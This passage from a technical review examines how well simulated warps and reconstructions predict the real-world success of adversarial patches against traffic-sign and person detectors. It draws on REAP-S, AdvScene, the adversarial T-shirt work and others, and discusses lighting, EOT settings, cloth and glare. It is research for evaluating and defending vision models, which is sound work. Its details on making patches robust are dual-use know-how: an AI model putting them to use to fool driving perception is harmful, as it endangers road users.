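| Octagon | 9% | 97.5% | 27.7% |
| Circle | 15% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 84.8% | 10.2% |
| Large diamond | 8% | 17.0% | 6.1% |
| Upside-down triangle | 10% | 16.4% | 3.8% |

The classes fall in a similar order in the synthetic test and on REAP-S. The rank correlation between the two columns, which would be 1 if the orders were the same and 0 if they were unrelated, is about 0.85, and it is about the same for YOLOF. The paper's claim that there is "no clear relationship" is therefore too strong for these figures, although some classes do change places. For example, the patch worked better on large rectangles than on medium ones in the synthetic test, but worse on REAP-S.

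Patch size probably explains much of the agreement. The four classes on which the patch covers the largest share of the sign are the four most vulnerable on REAP-S for both detectors, and they are also among the most vulnerable in the synthetic test.

The synthetic test fails to predict how well an attack will work on real signs. Six classes scored between 97% and 100% on synthetic signs, but between 26% and 89% on real ones. When nearly every synthetic attack succeeds, the test cannot distinguish a class that is just vulnerable enough from one that is extremely vulnerable, so small differences decide how the classes rank.

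The variety of real signs also matters. The synthetic test uses the same drawing of a circular sign to make the patch and to test it. REAP-S has nearly 8,000 circular signs with different symbols, colours and sizes in the picture, and one patch has to work on all of them. This could explain why success on circles fell by 73 points.

The high score for small diamonds (89.1%) may partly come from signs that the detector still found but put in the wrong size class. REAP-S separates small diamonds from large ones only by physical size, which is hard to judge in a photograph, and it counts a confusion between them as a successful attack.

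The synthetic scores also depend on settings that a tester might choose almost arbitrarily. For many classes, changing the range of random rotation used to make the patches shifted success by as much as 20 to 40 points.

### Lighting mattered more than the warp

The synthetic test and REAP-S differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the gap between them how much the geometry contributed. The team therefore changed one part of the REAP-S rendering at a time. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision (average precision averaged over the sign classes). A lower number means a more effective attack.

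| How the software rendered the patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective warp, lighting corrected | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| Affine warp, lighting corrected | 51.1 | 47.2 |
| Moved and scaled only, lighting corrected | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| Perspective warp, lighting not corrected | 39.3 | 30.6 |

Without the lighting correction, attack success rose by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. An uncorrected patch keeps its full range from black to white, even on a sign in deep shade, so its pattern has far more contrast than a camera would record. Hingun and colleagues say this extra contrast explains why synthetic tests overestimate attacks. It can't fully explain the overestimate, because the gaps between the synthetic test and REAP-S were more than twice as large, at 34 and 50 points.

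The estimate also depends on how the correction works. When the team used the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the 20th and 80th, which leaves the patch with more contrast, precision fell by about 6 points for both detectors. This change had a larger effect than replacing the perspective warp with simple moving and scaling. The team chose the 20th percentile because it gave the lowest colour error on the 44 photographed pairs, but fitting a curve to the sign's colours gave almost the same error (0.113 against 0.110).

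The average difference between the affine and perspective warps, 2.1 points, is too small to support a conclusion about perspective. Triangular signs have only three keypoints, so they should get the same warp in both settings, yet Faster R-CNN's precision on upright triangles was 54.9 in one and 50.8 in the other. Either the team computed the affine warp from different points in this experiment, or something else varied between runs.

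The effect was larger than average for some sign shapes. When the software only moved and scaled the patch, Faster R-CNN's precision fell by 14 points on small diamonds and 9 on small rectangles, but hardly changed on circles. A diamond is a square standing on its corner, so a patch placed without accounting for the sign's orientation may end up at a noticeably different position or angle.

### One view of each sign

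The warp probably mattered little because of the photographs the team used. Road signs face the traffic, and drivers see most of them from far away and nearly head-on. At a view angle of 20°, a sign appears only 6% narrower than from the front, so moving and scaling the patch already gives it close to the right shape. This shortcut would be much less accurate at 60°. The experiment therefore supports working on lighting before refining the warp, but only for ordinary street photographs of signs.

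REAP also shows each sign only from the angle at which it was photographed, and its success rate is an average over thousands of different signs, most of which appear only once. A 40% success rate could therefore mean that a patch works on certain signs from every angle, or on every sign from certain angles.

A tester could estimate the view angle of each circular sign in the benchmark, because the sign's short axis divided by its long axis is roughly the cosine of that angle. The tester could then sort these signs by angle and compare success rates. The estimates would be poor for small signs, since a one-pixel error on a head-on sign 20 pixels wide makes it look turned by 18°. Signs at large angles may also be nearer to the camera or in different kinds of street, and the tester would have to separate the effects of these differences from that of angle.

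Another of the team's experiments comes closer to testing a change of view. Against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, a single patch used on all signs of a class succeeded 5.1% of the time. Success rose to 16.0% when the attacker could make a separate patch for each sign, knowing exactly how it would appear in the photograph. Knowing the angle may explain part of that increase, but the attacker also knew each sign's design, size and lighting.

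*AdvScene* criticises this kind of evaluation, grouping REAP with datasets whose fixed or separately transformed images prevent a tester from moving the camera around one patch in one scene. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) avoids that restriction by working in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its software uses the patch's known three-dimensional position to compute the corners for each of the car's cameras and warp the patch to fit. It doesn't have to infer keypoints from an outline or guess the size of a sign, but it also doesn't use the real street scenes that were the main reason for building REAP.

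Large sets of test images have also become more common. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* used 94,000 images with 94 types of patch to compare 11 defences. But researchers still run the kind of small physical test that Hingun's team wanted to replace. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attached two printed bars to a real speed-limit sign, photographed it from four distances between 76 cm and 4.58 m, and gave each picture to four classifiers. The ordinary classifiers were right in 6 of 16 cases and the defended ones in 12 of 16. Those 16 cases come from only four camera positions, so they provide much less evidence about viewpoint than 16 different positions would.

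## Do warped images and photographs agree on when an attack works?

Hingun's team compared the position and colour of rendered and printed patches, but did not test whether a model makes the same mistakes on both. In *AdvScene*, Xiaoyong Yuan and Lan Zhang tested this on an image classifier. They photographed printed patches from many positions and simulated each photograph in two ways, by transforming a flat patch and pasting it in, and by rendering a three-dimensional model of the scene. Averaged over all views, the attack's success rate in both simulations was close to its rate in the photographs. For close-up photographs taken at a steep angle, the success rate with the pasted patch differed from the real one by 60 percentage points.

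### Seven objects, photographed and rebuilt

The test used seven objects: three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope, with about 305 images per object on average. Yuan and Zhang first photographed each bare object from many sides and rebuilt the scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small translucent blobs that software can render from new positions. They then picked a reference view and made a patch for it, meant to get one specific wrong label from a Vision Transformer (ViT), a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles.

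Next they printed the patch, attached it to the object and photographed it from different positions. Software estimated the camera's position for each photograph, and they generated the two simulated images from that position. Each photograph and its two simulated images form a matched capture.

Both simulations use the same background, a rendering of the rebuilt scene without the patch. Any difference between their results therefore comes from how each one draws the patch. Using this background also means the warped patch was never pasted into a real photograph, so the warp's results include any errors in the rebuilt background.

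### Adding the patch to the rebuilt scene

Each blob in the model has a centre, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour. To render a view, the software projects the blobs into the image and blends them. Adding a patch is hard because the attack supplies only one picture of the patched object, from the reference view. A pattern on a sign's surface and a smaller copy floating in front of it can look identical from one camera but very different from another.

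The software removes this ambiguity by assuming that the patch lies on a surface it can estimate:

1. It reads the depth of the rebuilt object at each pixel under the patch, keeps the nearest depths, which belong to the front surface, and fits a plane to those points.
2. It traces rays from the reference camera through the patch and puts new blobs near the points where the rays meet the plane. Their starting colours come from the attacked picture.
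3. It selects the existing blobs under the patch. It may change their colour and opacity, but not their position.
4. It adjusts both sets of blobs until the rendered patch matches the attacked picture. The new blobs can also change size and move slightly, but the software limits how far they can slide along the surface or drift away from it.

The main quantity that the software minimises is the average colour error inside the patch:

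$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = \frac{\sum_p M(p)\,\lVert I(p) - I^{\star}(p)\rVert_1}{\sum_p M(p)}$$

Here $p$ runs over the pixels, $M(p)$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $I$ is the current rendering and $I^{\star}$ is the attacked picture. Other terms penalise changes outside the patch, in the reference view and in a set of additional views. No attacked pictures exist for the additional views, so they can be used to restrict where the patch appears, but not to determine what it should look like.

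Yuan and Zhang also switched off parts of the method one at a time. When they didn't adjust the new blobs, the colour error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333, because the original blobs are too coarse to reproduce a fine pattern. When they removed the limits that hold the blobs to the surface, the colour error fell to 0.115 but the depth error in the additional views rose from 0.124 to 0.135, so the blobs fitted the one attacked picture better but the object's shape slightly worse. These tests measured colour and depth, so they don't show how much each part helps to predict whether an attack works.

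### Agreement by distance and angle

The success rate is the share of images that the ViT gives the attacker's chosen label. To compare a simulation with the photographs, Yuan and Zhang use what they call consistency:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - |\text{ASR}_{\text{simulated}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{photographed}}|$$

The table gives the success rates for every reported combination of distance and angle. The error is the simulated rate minus the photographed rate, rounded to a whole percentage point.

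| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Warp | Error of warp | Reconstruction | Error of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | −13 | 58.55% | −4 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | +27 | 31.71% | +1 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | +60 | 0.00% | 0 |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | −16 | 63.74% | +3 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | −2 | 53.40% | +4 |
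| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | −11 | 61.63% | −5 |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | −11 | 42.17% | +17 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | −12 | 34.79% | +15 |
| All images | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | +6 | 45.96% | +1 |

The last row gives an overall consistency of 93.54% for the warp and 99.30% for the reconstruction. The warp's figure is misleading because its errors partly cancel. The warp greatly overestimated success in two of the eight bins and underestimated it in the other six. The unweighted average of the consistency in each bin is about 81% for the warp and about 94% for the reconstruction.

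The reconstruction's 99.30% also depends on errors in different bins cancelling out. If every bin counted equally, the average success rate would be 39.3% in the photographs, 42.1% with the warp and 43.2% with the reconstruction. Consistency calculated from these averages would be 97.2% for the warp and 96.1% for the reconstruction, so the warp would appear better. The overall rate is a poor way to compare the two simulations because changing the mix of views can reverse their ranking. The bin-by-bin results favour the reconstruction much more clearly.

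Even within a bin, consistency compares only success rates. If two methods each succeeded on half the images, but never on the same ones, their consistency would still be 100%. With overall rates of 45.26% and 45.96%, the photographs and the reconstruction could have agreed on anywhere from 8.78% to 99.30% of the pairs. Unrelated outcomes would agree about half the time. Yuan and Zhang have the paired images needed to count the matches, but they report only the rates. The close, steep bin is an exception, because the reconstruction never succeeded there and the photographs succeeded in only 0.19% of the pairs, so the two must have agreed on the other 99.81%.

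The paper doesn't give the number of images or objects in each bin. The bin with the 0.19% success rate must have at least about 500 photographs, since one success among fewer would give a higher rate, but they may show only a few of the seven objects. The full set of photographs tests only seven patches, one for each object, and photographs of the same patch are not independent.

### The failure up close

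Yuan and Zhang attribute the 60-point error to the pasted patch keeping its head-on appearance when a real one would look squashed. But a correct perspective warp does squash the patch. The reconstruction starts by fitting a plane, so if both methods used the same plane and the same camera position, they should have put the pattern in almost the same place.

The baseline may not have been a full perspective warp. The paper says only that the baseline "geometrically transforms the optimized 2D patch according to that view" before pasting it in. The appendix lists the random transformations used to make the patches, but gives no matrix or procedure for the baseline.

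The baseline's results also suggest that it handled distance better than angle. Its success rate fell sharply beyond 3 m, as expected when a patch covers fewer pixels. But the rate rose with angle, from 50% to 60% within 1 m and from 44% to 56% between 1 and 3 m, whereas proper foreshortening would normally weaken a patch at steep angles. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the baseline left out foreshortening, because the mix of objects in each bin could produce a similar rise.

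In the photographs, the printed patches almost never worked within 1 m at angles beyond 45°. The steep angle can't be the whole reason, because between 1 and 3 m the patches worked 67% of the time at those angles, more often than from the front at the same distance.

One possible explanation is that "over 45°" covers very different views. At 50° a distant flat patch keeps 64% of its width, and at 75° it keeps 26%. If most of the close photographs were near 75° and most of those from 1 to 3 m were near 50°, the printed patches could fail up close and work from 1 to 3 m. If foreshortening did not affect the baseline, it would do about equally well at both distances, which fits its rates of 60% and 56%.

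The paper also doesn't define the angle precisely. If the angle is measured from the reference view instead of from the perpendicular to the patch, and the reference view was off to one side, some of the "steep" photographs could be almost head-on. The bins may also contain different objects. A weak patch can explain a low success rate in the photographs, but not the same patch's 60% success rate in the simulation.

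Yuan and Zhang could settle much of this with their data, which include an estimated camera position for each photograph and a fitted plane for each patch. These are enough to calculate the exact warp. If they filtered the resampled pattern properly and reported the results in narrower ranges of angle, the remaining error would show what a correct warp fails to reproduce.

### Errors from the front and from far away

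The warp was also 13 and 16 points too low in the two nearly head-on bins within 3 m, where foreshortening is slight. Printing is an obvious possible cause. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that an average of 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed versions, even with an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. That figure doesn't show how much the pixels changed, and the paper also found that most pixels change between two photographs of the same scene taken 30 seconds apart.

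Printing doesn't explain this error, because the reconstruction also took its colours from the digital patch and was still within 4 points of the photographs in both bins. The two simulations also shared a background, so the cause is more likely to be how the baseline resampled, coloured or blended the patch.

The ranking changes beyond 3 m, where the warp was closer to the photographs than the reconstruction in both bins. The warp was 11 and 12 points too low, while the reconstruction was 17 and 15 points too high. There is no bin for steep views at that distance. The warp was also closer at 1 to 3 m and 15° to 45°. Yuan and Zhang think the reconstruction does worse at long range because the object covers fewer pixels, so small errors in the model or the camera's position matter more. They therefore treat the photographs as a calibration step and rely mainly on results from short and medium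 distances.

Distance can make attacks less effective as well as simulations less accurate. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested printed patches on a Jeep photographed from a drone and found them ineffective. It gives the change of scale as a plausible reason, based on digital tests that varied the patch's relative size.

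### Angle, colour and light

A smaller comparison gives more encouraging results for simulated angles. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) used a webcam to film a fixed indoor scene with a few household objects and a picture of a person. They turned a printed patch in front of the camera, then inserted the same patch digitally at matching sizes and angles. Because they turned the patch instead of moving the camera, the rest of the scene stayed the same.

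The main patch was meant to stop the detector YOLOv3 from finding anything nearby. Both the printed and the digital versions kept working when tilted up to about 40° away from the camera, and both lost their effect when rotated more than 20° within their own plane. The patch therefore stopped working at roughly the same angles in simulation and in reality, although the digital version was stronger overall.

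The team also made small patches that overlapped a single object and were designed against YOLOv5. They measured the detector's confidence in that object, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. These are results for printed patches turned about one of the two axes that tilt them away from the camera:

| Object | No patch | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
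| Cup | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Bottle | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

For the bottle, the patch worked perfectly at 30° to either side and had almost no effect at 60°. A single "over 30°" bin would hide that change, just as *AdvScene*'s "over 45°" bin might. The cup's patch lowered confidence only slightly at −60° but worked well at 60°, so two views with the same foreshortening can still give different results.

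Schack's team found much larger disagreements when they changed the light. Brightening the room until parts of the image were overexposed stopped the printed patch from working, while the digital version worked equally well at every brightness. Under a coloured lamp, the printed patch failed over a wide range of hues that hardly affected the digital one. The team then trained a small neural network to imitate the lamp as closely as possible by adjusting brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. In their example, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the imitation, which the paper reports as a 64% discrepancy. The network was trained and tested on only 28 pictures of one scene, so this result shows that imitating coloured light can fail badly, but not how badly it usually fails.

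These results help reconcile *AdvScene* with REAP, in which Hingun and colleagues found that lighting affected attacks more than the choice of warp did. Hingun's team varied the rendering of patches on signs photographed mostly from near head-on, where errors in geometry have little effect. Yuan and Zhang moved the camera, sometimes to very steep angles, but did not study changes in lighting, and errors in lighting have little effect when the light hardly changes. Neither study varied both viewing angle and lighting over a wide range, so neither shows which matters more in general.

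### Sweeps over 87 rebuilt scenes

After the comparison with photographs, Yuan and Zhang used reconstructions to test far more viewpoints than would be practical to photograph. They rebuilt 59 scenes from CO3D, a public collection of objects filmed from many sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving dataset. For each scene, they made a patch from one reference view, covering 20% of the target object by default. All the results that follow come from rendered images, without printed patches.

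The sweeps change one of nine settings at a time. Yaw, pitch and roll turn the camera in place, while azimuth, elevation and radius move it around the object, up or down, and nearer or farther. The other three settings change the zoom and shift the image horizontally or vertically. With 91 values per setting and three noisy variants of each, each scene has 2,457 views, rendered with and without the patch.

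Only azimuth, elevation and radius change the camera's position. A single perspective warp of the whole picture can reproduce the other six changes, apart from anything that was outside the original frame, so those sweeps involve no new viewpoint in the sense that matters for a patch. If a patch fails when the camera yaws, the reason is that the object has moved within the frame or partly out of it, and not that the camera now sees the patch from the side. (In the tests by Lennon and colleagues, by contrast, yaw meant turning the patch itself.)

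Attacks on CO3D that aimed for one specific label succeeded most often near the reference view, and their success fell steeply as the camera moved away. Roll had less effect than other changes in viewpoint, probably because it keeps the patch the same size and in the same place on the object. Attacks that aimed for any wrong label or tried to hide the object from a detector, for which the paper reports attack gain, tolerated a wider range of views. Larger patches worked better but still failed at unfavourable distances and steep angles.

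On the Waymo scenes, the attacks tried to hide traffic signs from two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Viewpoint changes in one direction weakened the patch more than equal changes in the other, as one would expect for a sign at the side of the road. The reference view is already at an angle, so moving the camera one way brings it closer to head-on and moving it the other way makes the view steeper. The two detectors also responded differently to the same changes, so the range of viewpoints at which a patch works depends on both the patch and the model.

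The Waymo results call for more caution than the CO3D results. A car is rarely within 3 m of a road sign, and beyond that distance the reconstruction overestimated how often attacks succeeded in photographs. The photographs also covered only a ViT classifier and attacks aimed at a specific label, so nobody has checked the rendered results for detectors against printed patches.

When Yuan and Zhang took a patch made for an object in one CO3D scene and put it on another object of the same kind in a different scene, its success rate fell almost to the rate without a patch. Testing a patch on thousands of views of one book is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on another book.

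### Which training transformations widened the range?

Yuan and Zhang also used the CO3D reconstructions to find out which parts of Expectation over Transformation (EOT) help a patch survive a new view. They started with its overall strength, making patches with no random transformations and with three increasingly wide sets. These are the main geometric settings:

| Setting | Weak | Strong (default) | Very strong |
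|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed images per step | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Rotation within the image | ±5° | ±20° | ±30° |
| Scale | 0.95–1.05 | 0.7–1.25 | 0.6–1.4 |
| Movement, up to | 3 pixels | 12 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Perspective noise | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Patches made without EOT almost never worked away from the reference view, and weak EOT helped only slightly. Strong EOT greatly widened the range of distances and angles at which the patches worked, but very strong EOT gave no consistent further improvement. Stronger EOT used both wider ranges of transformations and more transformed images per step, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more varied views from that of averaging over more of them.

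They then kept only one kind of transformation at a time. Patches made with geometric changes alone (cropping, perspective, rotation, movement and scaling) did nearly as well as those made with full EOT when the camera moved to the side. Patches almost never worked when made with only blur, noise and image compression, or with only reduced resolution and coarser colour levels. Full EOT did better than geometry alone over a range of distances, so the other transformations seem to help once the patch tolerates geometric changes. They tested the geometric changes as a group, so the contribution of perspective is unknown.

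The experiment probably underestimates the benefit of training against camera and printing effects, because its test images were renderings that don't reproduce motion blur, glare or printing errors. The paper also found that penalising colours a printer can't reproduce made little difference, but the test involved no printing, so the penalty's main benefit could not appear.

Sava, Schulze and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Transformations on Physical Adversarial Attacks*, studied how the choice of transformations affects physical attacks at several distances and angles. Some transformations were essential for every target label but were not enough on their own to make an attack robust. The value of the others depended on the situation, and some helped at long range but not close up.

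## What does a photograph from a new angle contain that a warp lacks?

A perspective warp changes only where a pattern's colours land in the picture. A real change of view can also hide part of the pattern, alter the light coming off it and show the detector a different side of the object. Most of these omissions make a warp overstate how well an attack survives, but some make it understate this.

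### Curved surfaces

When a patch wraps around a curved object such as a bottle or a person's chest, turning the object hides part of the pattern behind the object's own edge. A warp can't reproduce this self-occlusion because it treats the patch as flat, and every part of a flat pattern stays in view as long as the camera is on the printed side.

Suppose a patch 0.30 m wide wraps around a cylinder with a radius of 0.15 m, and a distant camera photographs it. The patch covers 0.30/0.15 = 2 radians, or about 115°, of the cylinder, 57° to either side of the patch's centre line. Only surface within 90° of the camera's direction is visible. If the centre line starts out facing the camera and the cylinder turns by 60°, the patch runs from about 3° to 117° from that direction. The last 27°, or 24% of the patch, is out of sight.

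A point that faces an angle $\varphi$ away from the camera appears $0.15 \sin\varphi$ metres from the middle of the cylinder. The width of the visible part is therefore

$$0.15 \times (\sin 90° - \sin 2.7°) = 0.143\ \text{m}$$

A flat patch at the same angle would look $0.30 \times \cos 60° = 0.150$ m wide, so a flat warp gets the size right to within 5%. The content is badly wrong, as a division of the pattern into four equal vertical strips shows:

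| Strip of the pattern | Share of the visible width, flat warp | Share of the visible width, cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the camera | 25% | 50% |
| Next | 25% | 36% |
| Next | 25% | 14% |
| Farthest from the camera | 25% | Almost 0% |

The warped picture shows all four strips at half their width, whereas the photograph shows the nearest strip at almost full width and almost none of the farthest. The pattern's centre line is 12.3 cm from the near edge instead of 7.5 cm.

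The direction of the error depends on the angle:

| Turn | Width of flat patch | Width of wrapped patch | Share of wrapped pattern out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30.0 cm | 25.2 cm | 0% |
| 30° | 26.0 cm | 21.9 cm | 0% |
| 60° | 15.0 cm | 14.3 cm | 24% |
| 75° | 7.8 cm | 10.4 cm | 37% |
| 90° | 0 cm | 6.9 cm | 50% |

Up to about 63°, the flat patch looks wider than the wrapped one, so the warp probably overstates how well the attack works. At steeper angles, the flat patch shrinks to nothing while part of the wrapped one still faces the camera. The warp may then understate the attack's effectiveness, especially if the pattern repeats and can work when only part of it is visible, as patterned clothing does.

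Attackers often make the same simplification when they design a patch. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) points out that pasting the pattern into a flat picture during optimisation is inconsistent with a target that isn't flat. We can't calculate from geometry how much this reduces the attack's success, because that depends on whether the pattern still works without the strips that the camera can't see.

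### Folding cloth

A cylinder at least keeps its shape, but a T-shirt creases differently with every movement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, replaced the usual rigid warps with a flexible one based on recordings of real cloth:

1. They filmed people moving in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard, which gave 40 short videos with 2,003 frames.
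2. They marked four corners of the shirt by hand and used a perspective warp to align one frame roughly with another.
3. Software matched the checkerboard's crossing points, up to 128 of them, between the two frames.
4. They fitted a thin-plate spline, a smooth bending of the image, to the matched points, and applied such bends to the pattern while optimising it.

The spline gives the distance that a pixel at $\mathbf{p} = (x, y)$ moves in one direction:

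$$\Delta(\mathbf{p}) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 y + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(\lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p} \rVert), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

The first three terms form an affine warp. The sum adds a local bend of strength $c_i$ around each matched point $\mathbf{p}_i$. Horizontal and vertical movement need separate formulas, so with 128 points the flexible warp has 262 coefficients, compared with eight free parameters for a homography.

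The team compared patterns made with the spline, patterns made without it, and a pattern made by the method from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. They tested the patterns digitally on ten new videos from the same scenes, then printed them on white T-shirts and filmed people walking in the shirts. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, printed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, printed |
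|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Without the spline | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| With the spline | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

On real shirts, the spline added 20 points against YOLOv2 and 21 against Faster R-CNN. These gains measure how much the spline helps in making a pattern, not how much error a test has without it. But a tester who used only rigid warps would probably overrate the pattern made without the spline, because its makers optimised it for those warps.

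The flexible spline warp didn't close the gap between the digital and printed tests. Against YOLOv2, success fell from 74% in the digital test to 64% in indoor videos, 59% in new places and 47% outdoors. Xu and colleagues put the loss at around 10 points in all their physical settings, but only the indoor result fits that figure. They attribute the poor outdoor result to greater variation in the surroundings, such as changes in the light. The warp only moves pixels, so it can't add the shadow inside a crease.

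Cloth can also change shape while the camera stays in place. With the camera pointing straight at the wearer from 1 to 2 m away, the spline pattern succeeded 63% of the time when the wearer ran in place, 53% when crouching and 32% when sitting. A warp computed from the view angle would produce nearly the same patch in all three cases.

The pattern worked well when the wearer turned by up to 20°, but much less often at 30°. The team attribute the drop to occlusion. On the cylinder above, the whole pattern is still visible at 30°, although its farthest quarter takes up only a tenth of the visible width. The front of a torso is usually flatter than that cylinder, so folds or the wearer's arm probably hid more of the pattern than the curve of the body did.

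Researchers have continued to refine how they simulate cloth. *DAP* (Guesmi, 2024) adds a transformation that imitates creases, and reports success rates of up to 82.28% in digital tests and 65% in physical ones. Those figures come from different detectors, YOLOv7 and YOLOv3tiny, so the gap doesn't measure what the simulated creases left out. *UV-Attack* (2025) still describes moving clothes as difficult to simulate with basic transformations or a fixed 3D model, and *AdvScene* excludes moving clothes from its tests.

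### Shading and glare

Turning a patch by 60° and moving the camera 60° around it are geometrically equivalent, as the earlier calculation assumed, but they can differ in lighting. The brightness of a matte surface depends on how directly it faces the lamp, not on where the camera is. If a lamp shines from behind a head-on camera and the patch turns by 60°, the patch receives half as much of that lamp's light. If only the camera moves, the patch's brightness stays the same. A tester can therefore leave a matte sign's brightness unchanged when simulating a car that drives past it, but needs to adjust the brightness of a matte patch when simulating a pedestrian who turns around while wearing it.

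On a curved surface, the shading also varies across the pattern. If the lamp is in the same direction as the camera, the near edge of the patch on the cylinder is fully lit, the centre line gets half the light, and the surface fades to black where it curves out of sight. The lighting correction in REAP-S applies one brightness and one contrast setting to the whole patch, so it can't reproduce this variation.

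Glossy prints add glare, which depends on the camera's position. A shiny flat surface lit from 30° to the left of its perpendicular reflects the lamp towards a camera 30° to the right. The reflection adds light of the lamp's colour to everything printed there. Suppose the pattern's dark parts have a brightness of 0.1 and its light parts 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Glare of 0.5 raises the dark parts to 0.6 and the light parts to 1.2, which the camera records as 1. The contrast drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and any detail within the light parts is lost. Even fairly dull paper becomes shinier when the camera sees it nearly edge-on.

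A warp that starts from a clean digital file has no glare, so it tends to overstate how well the attack works. If the tester starts from a photograph with a bright reflection in it, the test may understate the attack, because the warp carries that reflection into every other view, while a real one would slide across the surface or vanish as the camera moved.

Simulated lighting is often too simple to include either effect. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* multiplies the whole training image by one random brightness factor and adds noise. The paper says its changes to the training images imitate shadows and reflections, among other things, but a single brightness factor can't darken only one side of a patch or put a bright spot on it.

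Schack's team found that overexposure and coloured light could make a printed patch fail while its digital copy still worked. Those tests changed the lighting but not the view angle, so they don't measure how much shading and glare matter when the camera moves.

### The lens and the camera's processing

A lens focuses sharply at only one distance, and a turned patch covers a range of distances. The flat patch at 60° and 2 m has its near edge at 1.87 m and its far edge at 2.13 m. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier, a camera focused on the centre blurs the near edge by less than a tenth of a pixel if it is a phone with a 2.5 mm lens opening, and by about 0.9 pixels if it is a large camera with a 25 mm opening. Focus therefore matters little for phones, but a large lens close to the patch could blur fine detail that a warp leaves sharp.

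The camera's software has a bigger effect. Most colour sensors record only one of the three primary colours at each pixel, and the software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It then typically reduces noise, sharpens edges, corrects the colours and compresses the file. When a real camera moves, the software does all of this to a pattern that the new angle has already narrowed. In a simulation, the tester warps either a digital file that no camera has processed or a photograph that a camera processed before the warp.

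Some processing also depends on the rest of the scene. If the camera moves and a bright window comes into view behind the patch, automatic exposure may darken the patch even though the light on it hasn't changed.

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) measured the effect of processing without any change of viewpoint. The researchers displayed altered images on a monitor and photographed them with a tripod-mounted camera pointed straight at its centre. Attacks tuned to one chain of processing steps succeeded 94.4% to 98.2% of the time on that chain, but only 14.5% to 66.6% of the time on most others. Attacks did transfer between one pair of chains, with success rates of 94.3% and 97.3%, so some kinds of processing are similar enough for an attack tuned to one to work almost as well on another.

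Those attacks altered whole images and targeted a specific processing chain, so a bold patch made without reference to any chain might vary less. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied patches meant to hide people from detectors. They optimised a patch against a neural network that imitates camera processing, while a second procedure adjusted that network's settings to weaken the patch as much as possible, so the patch had to work under unfavourable processing.

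The team tested the resulting patch and an earlier one called T-SEA on two cameras and four smartphones, keeping the scene the same for all six devices. They report that their patch hid people effectively on all of them. Because the devices also differ in lens and sensor, among other things, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of processing. It does address the practical problem that a tester who photographs a patch with only one phone learns little about how it would do on a different camera.

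Leaving out the camera's processing usually makes a simulated attack look too strong, because the attacker has tuned the pattern to pixels that no camera has altered. But sharpening, which is part of that processing, could make the attack stronger by restoring some of the contrast that distance and blur remove.

### The object and its background

The simplest image-plane simulation keeps the original photograph and warps only the patch. The person still faces the camera, but the patch appears as if seen from the side. The detector can still use the face and both shoulders, some of which would be out of sight in a real side view. This makes the person easier to detect and the attack harder. Pasting the warped patch into a photograph taken from the new angle avoids this problem, but requires such a photograph.

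The background affects how often the same patch fools a detector. *AngleRoCL* pasted patches that detectors mistake for stop signs into six street photographs and warped them to angles across ±90°. One set of 100 patches, made with an earlier method called NDDA, had an average success rate of 13.2% in one photograph and 35.8% in another, with the same angles and the same five detectors. In a smaller test with ten printed NDDA patches at each of three real sites, the average ranged from 18.7% to 28.3%.

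A change of view can also make the detector miss an object even without a patch. As the examples of attack gain showed, such a miss can be mistaken for the success of a patch meant to hide the object. Detectors learn mostly from pictures taken at common angles, and an unusual angle can hide the features they rely on.

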